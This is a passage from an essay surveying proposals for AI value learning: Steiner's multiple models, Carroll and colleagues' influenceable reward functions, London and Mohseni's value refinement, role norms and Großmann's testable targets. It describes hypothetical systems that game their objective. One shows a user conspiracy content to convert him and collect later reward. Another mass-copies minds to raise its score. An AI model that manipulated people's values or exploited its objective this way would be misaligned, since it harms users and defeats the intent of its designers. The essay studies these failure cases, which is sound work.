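The result is one function that scores every outcome. Armstrong's approach drops the requirement that something about Anna pick out that function, because the procedure's designer makes some of the choices that determine it. The system can still make mistakes about her partial preferences, or produce a function that overrides one she holds strongly. But the choice of scale is not a mistake unless Anna has a view about it. Armstrong judges the function by whether it is an adequate summary, and his approach makes explicit the decisions that are hidden in other methods. The drawback is that designers gain influence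 over the questions on which the person has said least.

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, goes further and accepts several answers. There are many reasonable ways to model a person as having values, and he doesn't think one of them must be the true one. He thinks we should stop measuring learned values by their distance from a true set and instead look at how much the reasonable versions disagree with one another. This approach doesn't require a single function, but a version would still be wrong if no reasonable model of the person supported it.

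Accepting several answers is harmless when they lead to similar actions, but a powerful system may seek out the cases where they don't. If it counted every copy of a mind separately, it could find that running more copies was the most efficient way to raise its score, and might fill warehouses with them. Those copies would be a waste if each mind counted only once. So a designer who follows Steiner also needs the system to be cautious about outcomes that the answers rate differently, which means giving up any benefits those outcomes might have brought.

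### When the system can change the values

All these proposals take the person's values as given while the system learns. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should aim at if its own actions can change them. Their model adds one ingredient to the usual description of an environment, a cognitive state θ. (This is a different use of the letter from the fixed parameter in an assistance game.) It covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge events, including their beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the outside world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function

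R_θ(s, a, s′)

for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. People in different states can therefore score the same event differently. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best according to every state the person could reach.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state he never wants to see them, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants more. If we score each step by what he wants at that step, the first showing scores −100 and every later one scores 100. The first two showings add up to zero, so the system gains from converting Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead.

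They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement of each step counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
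| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | Can't help them develop in better ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen state, such as an ideal one | Someone must choose the state |
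| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | May permit only doing nothing |

Using the initial reward can be unsafe, even though a system gains nothing by changing views that no longer count. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, though he would score every later step at −10.

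The last objective in the table is their own, and it resembles choice with a set of functions. The system may act only if, for every reachable θ, its plan is expected to do at least as well as doing nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

The system then looks for a plan that no other permitted plan beats. Bob in his natural state disagrees completely with Bob in his converted state, so here the system is permitted only to leave him alone.

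Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their deliberately tiny examples are enough to show that each objective can fail, but are little evidence of how often it would. The verdicts also rely on our intuition that converting Bob is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. If the system instead got Bob to practise the piano, which he dislikes until he gets used to it, we might want the system to persist. A designer therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

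One could make θ an input, giving a single function of the event and the person's state. The psychological experiments similarly suggested that values depend on both the option and the context. Carroll and colleagues reply that this does not solve the problem. The most natural reading of such a function scores each step by the person's state at that moment, and that objective rewards converting Bob.

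They also doubt that there is a "true reward function" behind the changing ones. Such a function would have to determine the correct way to combine the judgements a person makes in all their different states, and they suspect there may be no correct way. Even if the function exists, they don't expect anyone to reach it. A learner would need either a perfect account of how people's feedback departs from what they really want, or feedback from people in an ideal state that nobody can be in.

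Their doubt that we can access a person's value function is better supported than their doubt that it exists. They define a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available learning method would infer about someone in that state. Existing methods pick up hunger, mistakes and passing moods along with values, so a learned function can change while the person's deeper values stay the same. Eight objectives fail, but another might still work. Their work does establish that knowing every reward function a person could have, and how each action would change it, still wouldn't settle what to do. We would have a definite function for each state but no single target for the system, so the demand for exactly one function would not be met.

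### Refining values before acting

We normally welcome some changes in a person's values, such as those that come from thinking more carefully about the options. London and Mohseni study these changes. In their model, someone splits a broadly described option into more specific versions and values each one separately.

Suppose Anna's best option for Saturday is the hill walk, which she values at 4. She realises that she could go by the lake or through the woods. She expects that after some thought she will value one route at 5 and the other at 3, but she can't yet say which. The average is still 4, but she can then take the better route, so thinking first has an expected value of 5.

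London and Mohseni prove this in general under two conditions. The person's present value for the option must equal the average value they expect it to have after reflection. The person must also think the specific versions might turn out to differ in value. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two different numbers is greater than their average. If reflection also involves some loss, and each further round brings a smaller gain, one should continue while the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and a loss of 0.3 each time, Anna should stop after two rounds.

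Another of their theorems concerns conflicts between values. Suppose that "becoming a clarinettist" covers freelance work, which scores 1 for security, and a salaried place in an army band, which scores 11. Anna scores both at 10 for enjoyment. If she thinks that 30% of the ways of becoming a clarinettist lead to the band, the average security is 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4, as before. But the band is better than the clerk's job on both scales. With the raise, the clerk's job equals the band on security but is still worse on enjoyment, so Anna can choose the band without deciding how much security is worth.

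By the theorem, a discovery like this has some chance of happening if the person hasn't ruled out a suitable range of such results, but the chance may be small. Anna must also be able to choose the band. If she would first have to pass an audition that most people fail, noticing that the job exists doesn't give her the option of taking it.

This suggests that a value-learning system could look for better options before trying to work out exact weights. It would learn how specific options score on each of Anna's values, and could be wrong about those scores. It wouldn't need a single function when one option scores highest on every value, but the original gap remains when reflection finds no such option.

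London and Mohseni assume a complete value function at the finest level of detail: they start from an ideal agent who has already valued every possible act, and treat ordinary people as having a coarser version of that agent's view. Their theorems therefore don't show that reflection discovers values that were already there. They also consider only changes that make existing commitments more precise, setting aside experiences that transform what someone wants, so their result wouldn't support a system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist and labeled the change refinement.

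### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the target. They think a system should meet the standards that suit its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. For a general assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant instead of the user's whole value function.

On this view, a good assistant would help Anna understand both careers without telling her which is better, and leave the decision to her. It would let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm other people. It would still have to learn what Anna likes, but only as much as it needs to help her.

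Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this under another name. Developers usually ask raters which of a language model's answers is more helpful or less harmful. The raters then judge how good each answer is as an answer from an assistant, and needn't say which outcome they would want for themselves. This is a fair description of what many raters do, but their judgements can still be inconsistent, and combining them still involves a voting rule.

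A system can still fail to meet the proposal's standard. An assistant that pressed Anna to become a clerk would fail even if she later enjoyed the job. But the target no longer has to score every outcome, since a norm can require the assistant to leave a question to Anna. Facts about Anna also don't have to determine a complete function, because agreement between people is supposed to determine the norms.

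People may not agree on the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that they have no definitive list. Central terms such as "manipulation" are also hard to define. To forbid manipulation, we need to know which ways of changing someone's values are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues couldn't answer that question from their model. A role also limits what a system can do for us. An assistant can leave questions about copied minds to Anna, but a system that allocated computing power between copies and other people would have to act on some view of how much the copies matter.

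### Targets that someone can test

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that we should fix a target before we judge whether a system has met it. Otherwise, people can call any bad result "unintended" afterwards. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users would probably have been delighted. If Transformers later caused great harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to call the system misaligned. Großmann compares fixing the target first to negligence law, where courts consider what someone could have known when they acted.

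He doesn't think that human values can supply such a target. People disagree about them, evidence about them is incomplete, and they change over time, partly because of AI systems. Only some of these problems cast doubt on whether a target exists. Anna's values could change every year and still form a complete function each year. Change becomes a deeper problem when a system can influence which values she will have, because someone must then decide which year's function it should serve.

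Engineers can still specify narrower targets, such as a list of approved actions. Suppose Anna's assistant may spend up to €200 without asking her and may never send a message in her name. Anyone with the records can check whether it kept to these limits. A written document defines the target, which can meet all the demands of uniqueness and coverage within its narrow domain. The assistant doesn't need to learn any values to follow these rules, but it could follow them all and still waste Anna's money on things she didn't want. Soares's example of the cancer machine showed why people hoped to avoid relying on written goals.

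Großmann adds that even a clear target doesn't give a general guarantee. He cites proofs that checking a property over all of a neural network's possible inputs is computationally intractable in the worst case. Those proofs don't rule out success in restricted cases, and a spending limit that ordinary software enforces is a good candidate. He concludes that institutions should keep monitoring what AI systems do to society, whatever tests the systems have passed.

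### The case for keeping a single function

A defender of the single function can accept that Anna has gaps and still say that a system acting for her needs to fill them. No other career dominates the librarian's job, but a coin toss between clerk and clarinettist does, because it averages 7 for both security and enjoyment. In general, if a system has finitely many options and can also choose by lottery, every option that remains undominated is the best, or joint best, under some weight in the set. So a system that plans ahead and avoids dominated choices will act as if it had settled on one weight.

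This is a good argument for *using* a function. If the assistant adopts w = ½, it keeps Anna in the clerk's job with a raise, at 8, and never starts the swaps that would make her worse off. It doesn't need a record of what she has turned down, and because ½ lies inside the set, it never picks an option that her values rule out. But the argument gives no reason to think that ½ was Anna's weight, since an assistant that adopted 0.3 would be just as coherent and would have her become a clarinettist.

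The choice of weight matters more for a widely used system than for one person. If a million people had Anna's gap and used the same assistant, the assistant would steer them all towards the same career, although none of them preferred it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as a reason for building systems that leave such gaps open. A designer could reduce the problem by drawing a different weight for each person and keeping it fixed, so that each assistant stayed consistent but they didn't all steer people the same way.

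The other defence is that an approximate function may be good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for limited tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or comfort against time. If a shopping assistant slightly misjudges how much Anna cares about ripe tomatoes, she loses little and can correct the assistant next week.

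Großmann agrees that many applications don't need perfection, but he warns that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the failures are minor, such as bad tomatoes, or irreversible.

An approximation can also be accurate on familiar cases and badly wrong on others. The per-head and per-mind functions give identical values until someone copies a mind. After that, either function can be approximately right about copies only if there is a correct value to approximate.
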